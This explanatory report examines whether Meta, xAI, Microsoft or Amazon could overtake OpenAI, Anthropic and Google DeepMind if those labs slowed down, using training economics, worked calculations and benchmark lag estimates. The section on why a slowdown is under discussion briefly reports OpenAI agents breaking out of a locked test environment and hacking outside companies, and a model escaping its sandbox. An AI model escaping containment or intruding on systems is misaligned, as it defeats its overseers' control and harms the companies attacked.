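# Whether Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon could take the lead in AI if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind slowed down

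## The companies, the leading labs and the idea of a slowdown

For several years, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Four other large American companies, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, also train general-purpose models, but theirs are usually less capable. In 2026, staff and executives at the leading companies began to argue openly for slowing the development of more powerful models. Whether a slowdown at those companies would slow AI as a whole depends partly on the other four, because one of them might keep going and take the lead.

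The *frontier* is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the *leading labs*, whatever their rank in a particular month, and Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon are the *second-tier developers*. A *slowdown* is any reduction, voluntary or forced, in how fast a lab trains or releases more capable models. A *pause* is a slowdown in which the lab stops training or releasing them entirely.

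### The leading labs

All seven companies make large language models, which are programs that read and write text and computer code. Many of these models now also work as agents, using other software to carry out long tasks step by step.

OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015, makes ChatGPT and builds the GPT models behind it with its own research staff. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, came out in mid-November 2026. OpenAI earns its money from ChatGPT subscriptions and from businesses and programmers who pay to use its models in their own products.

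Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. It makes the Claude models and sells them mainly to businesses and software developers, but also to individual subscribers. Anthropic introduced its newest widely available model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026.

Google DeepMind is Google's AI lab, which Google created in 2023 by merging two research groups, DeepMind in London and Google Brain in California. It builds the Gemini models, and Gemini 4 was the strongest of these available to the public at the start of December 2026. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, the lab doesn't have to depend on revenue from its models, because Google makes most of its money from advertising and some of the rest from renting out computing power.

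### The second-tier developers

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and earns nearly all of its income from advertising. Its models come from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg set up in June 2025. He put it under Alexandr Wang, who had until then headed the data company Scale AI. The division's Muse models succeeded Meta's Llama family, and its flagships, Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full, date from 12 October 2026. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that outside programmers can pay to use Muse Wonder and that Meta plans to put it into its Muse assistant, at first for paying subscribers.

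Elon Musk founded xAI with eleven researchers in March 2023. It makes the Grok models and has owned the social network X since 2025. In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI and made it a subsidiary, which became SpaceXAI in July. In October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" in place of AI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). "xAI" is still the simplest name for the company. Its newest model, Grok 4.7, came out on 21 September 2026. Its revenue comes from subscriptions, advertising on X, fees for using Grok, the programming tool Cursor (which SpaceX bought for $60 billion in stock) and renting data centres to other AI companies, including Anthropic. In 2025 xAI had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

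Microsoft makes its money from software subscriptions, Windows and its cloud business Azure, which rents computing power to other firms. Its division Microsoft AI has a superintelligence team, led by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, that builds the MAI models. Microsoft announced seven of them on 17 November 2026, including MAI Code 2, a model for its programming assistant GitHub Copilot, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026). Much of the AI Microsoft sells, though, is OpenAI's work. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to Azure customers, uses them in its own Copilot products and owns a stake in OpenAI that may be worth over $100 billion, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news item based on reporting by Business Insider. But in July 2026 Microsoft was already moving some app features from OpenAI's and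 Anthropic's models to its own, Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*.

Amazon gets most of its revenue from retail and much of its profit from Amazon Web Services, a cloud business like Azure. Its artificial general intelligence (AGI) group introduced the Nova family of models in December 2024. Amazon's newest model, Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026 with open weights, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Amazon's position is similar to Microsoft's because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud.

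"Second tier" describes where these four companies have usually stood, but some 2026 rankings contradict it. Wang told Fried that the Muse Wonder models were "true frontier models", and Meta published test results in which they matched or beat the latest from OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2026, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* described Meta and SpaceX as "long stuck in AI's second tier" but now closing the gap, with a Grok model about level with one of OpenAI's on a well-known index. It also quoted a portfolio manager, John Belton, who would not say that they had caught up, and a Meta employee who thought the company was still behind. The article noted that the leading labs had stronger unreleased models, so comparing public products makes the followers look closer than they are. Google's own place looked less secure after several of its top researchers left, including its chief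 scientist.

### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the rules for calculating with them. At first the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. Training is the process of adjusting the parameters.

The first and broadest stage is *pretraining*. Software splits a huge amount of text into tokens, each a word or part of one. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts all the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. This minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. After trillions of such steps, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help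 it predict the next token.

Pretraining produces a base model. In October 2026, Microsoft announced a base model called MAI-Base-2 with 2.8 trillion parameters, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported. Only 80 billion, about 3%, are active at a time. This "mixture of experts" design sends each token through a small part of the network, so the model can store a lot of information without using all its parameters at once.

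A base model continues text well but is not yet very good at completing tasks. The next big stage of training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. For example, it might try many times to fix a faulty program while an automatic test checks each attempt. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. At this stage, xAI trained Grok 4.7 on harder tasks and for longer than its previous model, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

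The next stage is *deployment*, when the developer tests the model, adds safeguards against misuse and connects it to products. For an agent, the developer also builds a "harness", the software around the model that gives it tools and can divide a job among several copies.

In late May 2026 Musk disclosed V9, the base model for Grok 4.5, which has 1.5 trillion parameters. xAI trained it further on data from Cursor, and by 28 June SpaceX and Tesla employees were testing it while reinforcement learning continued, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). xAI released Grok 4.5 to the public on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), about six weeks after Musk disclosed the base model.

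Deutscher notes that developers often build several releases on one base model. A lab that stopped pretraining could therefore keep improving its existing base model through reinforcement learning, and its products might keep getting better for some time. An agreement to slow down would have to specify which stage of training it covers.

The most visible input to AI development is *compute*, the specialised chips and the calculations done on them, together with the electricity to run them. Zou's *xAI*, a January 2026 profile of the company for investors, puts the need at hundreds of thousands of advanced chips and the networks that join them. Meta says it trained Muse Wonder in its Prometheus data centre, which is on the scale of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

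The chips are useless without researchers who know how to use them. Some of their methods are in published papers, but others exist only inside the companies, as unpublished code and experience of what goes wrong in a large training run. Companies also need public text for pretraining and, for later stages, rarer data such as records of programmers at work, which xAI obtained through Cursor.

A company can buy most of these things, though some take longer than others. Zuckerberg put $14.3 billion into Scale AI in the deal that brought Wang to Meta, according to Axios. A company can order chips or hire a well-known scientist within months, if others are willing to sell or move, but a research group that works well together is harder to buy.

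### Training a model and running it

The same kinds of chips are used for *training*, which produces the model, and *serving*, which engineers call inference and which means running the finished model to answer customers. A large training run needs many thousands of chips to exchange results constantly for weeks or months. Serving consists of millions of separate requests, which a company can spread across many buildings and even run on older chips.

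Training and serving also differ in how their use of compute grows. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it handles in serving. Training takes about three times as many, because it also involves calculating how to adjust every parameter. With 80 billion active parameters, that comes to about 160 billion operations per token in serving and 480 billion in training. Pretraining on a given body of text happens once, whereas serving continues for as long as people use the model. Once customers have put more than three times as many tokens through the model as it saw in pretraining, serving has used more compute than pretraining.

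Serving models also brings in the revenue. xAI's prices for Grok 4.7 start at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. At those rates, a request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs the customer 2.6 cents.

The number of chips a second-tier developer owns can mislead, because the company may have promised most of them to customers or spread them across sites that cannot work together on one training run. A better measure is *usable compute*, the chips that a developer controls and can combine for a single large run. In a slowdown, the leading labs could stop training new models but continue serving existing ones, keeping their income and customers while frontier capabilities stayed the same.

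### Why a slowdown is under discussion

Calls for a pause came mostly from academics and critics of the industry until the summer of 2026, when they began to come from inside it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the change to a series of disclosures by the labs. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades in widely used software. On 4 June it called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without much human oversight. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,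 said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

Hardly any of them proposed that one lab should slow down alone. Axios compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two labs both believe AI would be safer if both slowed down. Racing still looks better to each lab, because it would take the lead if its rival slowed and keep its place if its rival raced. Slowing down while the rival raced would make the world little safer. So both race, though both would have preferred to slow down together.

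An agreement among the three leading labs would resolve the dilemma among themselves, but they would still face it with every other developer. If Meta or xAI could continue from where the leaders stopped, one of them would take the lead after some delay and progress would resume. The slowdown would then have changed who leads AI more than how fast AI advances, and the result could be worse than no slowdown if the new leader took fewer precautions. If the second-tier developers instead depend on the leaders for methods, for models to learn from or for proof that an approach works, they would slow down too, and an agreement among three companies would do much to slow AI overall. The same problem arises abroad. According to Axios, American labs and officials fear that Chinese developers would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone.

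Whether other companies could take the lead affects whether the leading labs slow down at all. A lab that expects Meta or xAI to overtake it if it slows down has a strong reason to keep going, even if that expectation is wrong.

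## What taking the lead would mean

If the leading labs slowed down, a second-tier developer could take the lead in three senses, only one of which would undo the slowdown.

The developer might catch up by building a model as capable as the best one the leading labs have released. This is the easiest to do, because the developer knows that the target is reachable and can study a finished product. Catching up would give one more company powerful abilities, including dangerous ones such as finding security flaws, but it would not produce an AI more capable than any that already exists.

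The developer might also hold first place by default. Suppose the three leading labs stopped releasing models and Meta then released one slightly better than anything on sale. Meta would top the public rankings even if the leading labs had stronger models they hadn't released. In that case, Meta's model wouldn't have advanced the frontier, which includes unreleased models.

Or the developer might advance the frontier by building a model more capable than any that existed when the leaders stopped and then improving on it. People who want a slowdown usually want it to give safety research time to catch up with capabilities, and a developer that advanced the frontier would take that time away.

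### Kinds of slowdown

How easily a follower could do any of this depends on what exactly the leading labs stop doing.

A lab might stop training its most advanced models. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a closed test environment). OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra three months later, so such a pause doesn't have to interrupt releases.

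A lab can also delay one training run and continue its other work. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept its current Claude models on sale and moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment projects, which aim to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart".

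The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the effect is much smaller. Under its model of AI progress, the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland (2026) considers this a slight underestimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the January run can use what they learn.

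*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Lifland expects this wait, though much shorter, to matter more if Anthropic applies it to every new model while AI is taking over AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. If these uncertain forecasts are right, the length of a delay is a poor guide to how much it slows progress.

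If a lab delays only its releases, the frontier keeps advancing where the public can't see it. Followers will seem to be closing the gap when they may be falling further behind. But some of them may still get access to the unreleased models. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 but gave about 40 organisations access, including Microsoft and Google, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

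Another option is to keep training at a lower pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks, defines a doubled pace as two years' normal progress in one, and a halved pace could be measured in a similar way. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together are worth nine times the compute. A year at double pace would multiply this effective compute by 9 × 9 = 81. By the same reasoning, a year at half pace would multiply it by √9 = 3. Halving a lab's chips or researchers wouldn't necessarily halve its pace, because progress isn't proportional to either.

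The number of labs that slow down also matters. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be working at full speed, and Meta or xAI would have to overtake both to lead. A second-tier developer would have a much better chance if all three slowed down together.

Finally, the three labs might keep selling their existing models or withdraw them. If they keep selling them, other companies can keep studying the models and learning from their outputs. If all three withdrew their models, another company would immediately take the lead by default, but it would lose the models it had been learning from. Governments can also force a withdrawal. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

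### The argument in five premises

In an online forum discussion about whether leading labs should slow down, one commenter gave a short version of the case that others would replace them. Language models now look so promising, the commenter wrote, that without the three leading labs "the field would be set back a year or two" before others replaced them. The full argument supposes that all three labs slow down and leave their existing models on sale. It has five premises:

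1. **Close enough.** At least one second-tier developer is only months behind the frontier, counting the leaders' unreleased models.
2. **Usable compute.** That developer has enough of it to train a model beyond the present frontier.
3. **Research depth.** Its staff can find new training methods and make them work at scale, as well as repeat known ones.
4. **Progress without a leader.** It can keep improving when no stronger model exists to learn from or to prove that an approach works.
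5. **Will and permission.** Its owners would choose to go on, and governments would let them.

If all five are true, that developer would advance the frontier after some delay.

The same company has to satisfy all five premises. Microsoft's data centres wouldn't help xAI's researchers, for example, unless xAI could rent them. Small doubts about each premise also add up. If each had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. But only one of the four second-tier developers has to succeed for the argument to hold.

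A developer that can only make progress by following a leader could still catch up with the leaders' released models, but it could not get far beyond them. Matching a six-month-old Claude model therefore wouldn't be enough to show that Meta or Amazon could replace Anthropic at the frontier.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much each premise matters. The numbers are purely illustrative. Let the frontier's pace before the slowdown be 1, and measure distance in months of progress at that pace. The time a follower needs to draw level is then:

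months to draw level = (public lag + unreleased progress) ÷ (follower's pace − leaders' pace)

| Number in the example | What it stands for | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | How far the follower is behind the best public model | Close enough |
| 3 months | How far the leaders' unreleased models are ahead of their public ones | Close enough |
| 0.8 | The follower's pace while someone is ahead | Usable compute and research depth |
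| 0.5 | The follower's pace once nobody is ahead | Progress without a leader |
| 0 or 0.5 | The leaders' pace during the slowdown | The kind of slowdown |

The follower can keep going only if its owners are willing and governments permit it. If either stopped it, it would never catch up.

If the leaders stop completely and have no unreleased progress, the follower reaches the stopping point in 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 months. If they stop but hold three months of unreleased progress, the follower has seven months of progress to make up and needs 7 ÷ 0.8 = 8.75 months.

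There is some evidence of unreleased progress, but it is hard to convert into a lead in months. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses Anthropic's account of its models as of July 2026. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's own researchers, an unreleased model scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz notes that the unreleased model may be specialised for internal work, in which case its general lead could be smaller.

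Now suppose that the leaders slow to half pace and have no unreleased models. They advance at 0.5 and the follower at 0.8, so the gap closes by 0.3 a month and takes 4 ÷ 0.3, or about 13 months, to disappear. This result depends heavily on the follower's pace. At a pace of 1 the follower would need 8 months, and at 0.6 it would need 40. If the leaders stopped completely, it would need 4 months at a pace of 1 and just under 7 at 0.6.

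The figure of 0.8 is questionable. A developer that has stayed four months behind for a year has been moving as fast as the frontier, at a pace of 1. Using 0.8 assumes either that the follower was already falling further behind or that it slows down somewhat when the leaders stop releasing new models.

A follower advances the frontier only after it passes the leaders. Its pace might fall once it catches up, because finding a method usually takes longer than copying one. Suppose it falls to half the frontier's pace before the slowdown. If the leaders stopped with no unreleased progress, the follower would catch up after 5 months and advance the frontier by 3.5 months' worth of progress in the other 7 months of the first year. If the leaders had three months of unreleased progress, the follower would have only 3.25 months left after catching up, and would advance the frontier by about 1.6 months'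 worth. Without the slowdown, the frontier would have advanced by 12 months' worth.

The follower could slow down even sooner, since it can't learn from models it has no access to. Its pace might fall to 0.5 as soon as it passed the leaders' last public model, after 5 months. It would then need another 6 months to match the leaders' three months of unreleased progress. In the one remaining month of the year, it would cover half a month's worth of new ground.

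If the leaders continued at half pace, the follower would catch up after 13 months, then slow to their pace and never get ahead.

These numbers also allow a rough check of the forum comment. Suppose the leaders had three months of unreleased progress when they stopped and would have finished a new model six months later. The follower would need 8.75 months to reach the leaders' stopping point and another 12 months to finish the model at half the leaders' pace, or 20.75 months in all. The model would arrive nearly 15 months late, which is within the commenter's "year or two".

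### Why the leading labs object to pausing alone

Anthropic once promised to pause by itself if it had to. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it would stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026 and gave a collective action problem as its main reason, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

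Anthropic argued in the July 2026 version of the policy that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the company said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

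Anthropic had made the same case in *When AI builds itself*, its June essay calling for a coordinated pause. It wrote that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish little else. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that outsiders could verify. Well-funded labs in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Verifying a pause would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead.

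OpenAI has also preferred to act jointly. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

This reasoning suits Anthropic's commercial interests, because a company near the front keeps its position if everyone stops but loses it if it stops alone. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before it published the June essay, according to the analysis from Fudan University. The analysis also quotes critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, who accused the company of seeking government help to protect its position. The argument could still be right, but Anthropic's stake in it is a good reason to ask who would take the lead.

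If one lab paused briefly, another leading lab would probably take the lead. In response to the June essay, one forum writer proposed that Anthropic pause for three months and challenge its rivals to join it. At a pace of 0.8, a second-tier developer four months behind Anthropic would make up 2.4 months and still be 1.6 months behind, even ignoring Anthropic's unreleased models. OpenAI or Google DeepMind, starting closer, could well pass Anthropic. So Anthropic may be right that it would lose the lead by pausing alone, but that doesn't mean Meta or xAI could take the lead from all three labs.

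The main reply to Anthropic is that other labs might imitate a pause, which Amodei's own theory of influence partly supports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals adopt a company's responsible practices because they want to attract the same recruits and customers. Amodei thinks this works best for the company in the lead, but also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that a company can set an example from second place, so it needn't race for first to have influence. If so, a lab that paused and lost its lead would keep some of its influence over others.

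The events of 2026 are consistent with imitation but don't prove it. OpenAI paused frontier training in August and Anthropic delayed a run in November, but Amodei presented the delay as a decision to meet a higher safety standard and did not credit OpenAI's example. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably when Amodei first called for slower progress, in a September essay. Musk's xAI still released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, about a week after the essay. That release isn't strong evidence against imitation, because xAI must have done most of the training before the essay appeared. If xAI postponed its next pretraining run, that would be much better evidence that a leading lab's restraint can spread.

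## How far behind the second-tier developers are

In August 2026, the newest models from Meta and xAI were between two and eight months behind the best models the leading labs were selling. The range is wide because two commonly used indexes of AI capability produced different estimates. Microsoft and Amazon are harder to place because one of these indexes had no score for any model they released after December 2024.

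### Turning scores into months

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by combining results from nearly 40 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fits a statistical model to all the results at once. Each AI model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

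expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Many models have taken several of the same tests, so the fit can estimate capabilities and difficulties together and compare an old model with a new one even if they share no test. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

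A single number makes sense only if models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and they mostly do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two tests rank the models identically.

According to Epoch AI, progress became 90% faster in April 2024. Since then, the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, so a model five points below the frontier is about four months behind it. If the frontier moved at only six points a year, the same gap would amount to ten months.

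In early 2026, a writer on an online forum used this method to work out how far each developer had been from the trend line at its best and worst moments:

| Developer | Smallest lag | Largest lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead of the trend (December 2024) | 5.7 months (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 months ahead of the trend (May 2024) | 7.2 months (May 2024) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 months (February 2025) | 7.1 months (February 2025) |
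| xAI | 1.0 month (July 2025) | 11.5 months (April 2025) |
| Meta | 5.0 months (July 2024) | 19.5 months (February 2026) |

A developer that releases nothing falls another month behind every month, then narrows the gap in a single day when it releases its next model. Anthropic's largest and smallest lags therefore both fall in February 2025, just before and just after a release. xAI's lag was largest just before Grok 3 came out and smallest three months later, with Grok 4. Meta's lag of 19.5 months was still growing at the time of the calculation, because Meta had not released a major model since Llama 4 in April 2025.

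The writer's example of converting scores into dates wrongly matches a score of 137.5 to the frontier in February 2025. If GPT-5 was on the trend at 150 in August 2025, the trend reached 137.5 ten months earlier, in October 2024. The February date would be right only if GPT-5 was four months ahead of the trend, but the writer's figures never put OpenAI more than 1.6 months ahead.

The mistake doesn't seem to affect the lags. Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's best model at the time, scored 132.7. That is 17.3 points below GPT-5 and nearly 14 months behind it, which puts Maverick level with the frontier of June 2024. By February 2026 it was therefore about 20 months behind, close to the writer's figure of 19.5 months.

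### The lag in August 2026

Scores that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026 allow the same calculation for newer models. In this data, the frontier trend line passed 137.5 in mid-September 2024 and has risen 14 points a year since then. Each model's lag below is the time between the day the trend line reached its score and the day the model came out.

| Model | Released | ECI | Trend reached this score | Lag at release | Points below the best public model |
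|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 3 Dec 2024 | 123.9 | May 2023 | 19.1 months | 12.8 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 12 Dec 2024 | 131.0 | June 2024 | 5.9 months | 5.6 |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 146.9 | May 2025 | 1.7 months | 0.6 |
| xAI Grok 4.20 | 17 Feb 2026 | 152.1 | Sept 2025 | 4.7 months | 4.1 |
| Meta Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 152.6 | Oct 2025 | 5.9 months | 6.0 |
| xAI Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 153.9 | Nov 2025 | 7.8 months | 8.6 |
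| Meta Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 154.3 | Nov 2025 | 7.4 months | 8.2 |
| Meta Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 Aug 2026 | 155.2 | Dec 2025 | 7.6 months | 7.3 |
| xAI Grok 4.6 | 12 Aug 2026 | 156.2 | Jan 2026 | 7.0 months | 6.3 |

xAI almost drew level with the frontier in July 2025 and then lost about six months over the following year. Meta's first Muse model cut its lag from a year and a half to about six months, but the next two were slightly further behind the trend, even though each scored higher than the last. The frontier was rising faster.

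Both companies do better in the last column. xAI's gap to the best public model shrank from 8.6 points to 6.3 in five weeks that summer, partly because no leading lab released a model with a higher ECI score than Claude Fable 5, which had come out on 9 June.

Grok 4.6's lag can also be measured in other reasonable ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reached the same score on 5 February 2026, which makes Grok 4.6 about six months late. Dividing its 6.3-point gap by the frontier's rate of improvement gives 5.4 months. The 90% interval for Grok 4.6's score is 154.5 to 158.3, which corresponds to a lag of 5.2 to 8.4 months behind the trend.

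Google's highest-scoring model in the same data, Gemini 3.7 Flash, came out on 13 August with a score of 157.1, about six months behind the trend. On this measure, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a clear lead over xAI and Meta that month.

The Microsoft and Amazon results are too old to show much about how far behind either company is now. Amazon's Nova Pro scored lower than the original GPT-4, which was then more than 20 months old, and Microsoft's Phi-4 was a small research model. Both companies now have much newer models, including Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 and Amazon's Ergo.

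ECI scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds results. An earlier fit gave Muse Spark 155.1, which is above its September score by more than two months' progress. The same analysis found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months, since January 2026. The frontier moves in jumps, so the same gap in points can correspond to quite different gaps in time. At 14 points a year, eight points would be about seven months, and Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

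### The dispute over xAI

After xAI released Grok 4.20 in early 2026, participants in an online forum disagreed about whether the company was three or seven months behind. The participant who estimated three months argued that a seven-month lag would mean Grok 4.20 was only as good as the leaders' models from August 2025. Grok 4.20's results on the ARC-AGI tests, which use visual puzzles to measure reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, were close to the best at the time.

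The ECI data give only a rough estimate of how far behind Grok 4.20 was at its release. The central estimate is a lag of 4.7 months, but the 90% interval for the model's ECI score runs from 149.3 to 154.1, which corresponds to a lag of 7.0 months at the low end and 3.0 months at the high end.

The two sides may also have been measuring the lag differently. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Grok 4.20's score three months before Grok 4.20 came out. But xAI's lag behind the trend line grew to seven months by late April, because its next model, a test version of Grok 4.3, scored lower than Grok 4.20.

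### A second index

xAI and Meta looked much closer to the frontier on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives every model under the same conditions. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

Artificial Analysis replaces the tests in its index as models master them, so scores from different versions are not comparable. In April, its *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) reported a score of 53 for that model on version 4.0. Version 4.1, released in June, upgraded three tests, dropped one and gave more weight to work as an agent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A month later Grok 4.5 scored 54. *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes this as a gain of 16 points over Grok 4.3, which means Grok 4.3 scored only 38 on version 4.1.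 Comparing the published scores of 53 and 54 would miss nearly all of xAI's improvement.

The change reversed the order of two models. Meta's Muse Spark had scored 52 in April, one point below Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports that Muse Spark scored 43 on version 4.1, which is five points above Grok 4.3.

Muse Wonder's score also fell from 52 at its launch on 12 October to 44 in November because version 5 came into use in between. Artificial Analysis gave an older Meta model, Muse Spark 1.3, 48 points on version 4.3, and its *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)* lists 36 on version 5. That 12-point drop is larger than Muse Wonder's drop of eight. The 44 is for the standard Muse Wonder, so it doesn't show how capable Muse Wonder Full is.

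| Date in 2026 | Index version | Second-tier model | Score | Best leading-lab model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | 4.0 | Muse Spark | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | all higher |
| 30 April | 4.0 | Grok 4.3 | 53 | (as above; Muse Spark one point lower) | |
| July | 4.1 | Grok 4.3, rescored | 38 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| July | 4.1 | Muse Spark, rescored | 43 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
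| 8 July | 4.1 | Grok 4.5 | 54 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| 10 July | 4.1 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| 5 August | 4.1 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 |
| 12 August | 4.1.1 | Grok 4.6 | 61 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| September | 4.3 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| 12 October | probably 4.3 | Muse Wonder | 52 | Claude Opus 5.5, first from 22 September | above 53 |
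| November | 5 | Muse Wonder | 44 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| Late 2026 | 5 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 36 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| Late 2026 | 5 | Grok 4.7 | 35 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |

These scores can also be used to estimate each developer's lag in months, by finding when a leading lab first released a model that scored higher on the same version of the index. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scored 62, so Grok 4.6 was about two months behind. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 54 that month, just below the 55 of GPT-5.5, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*. GPT-5.5 was released on 23 April, so Meta was about three and a half months behind. For the same two models, the ECI gives a lag of seven months or more.

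The two indexes measure different things. Version 4.1 favoured agentic tasks, which Grok 4.6 does best. Only Claude Opus 5 beat Grok on a test of office tasks from real occupations. The ECI draws on a broader set of benchmarks and puts older and newer ones on the same scale.

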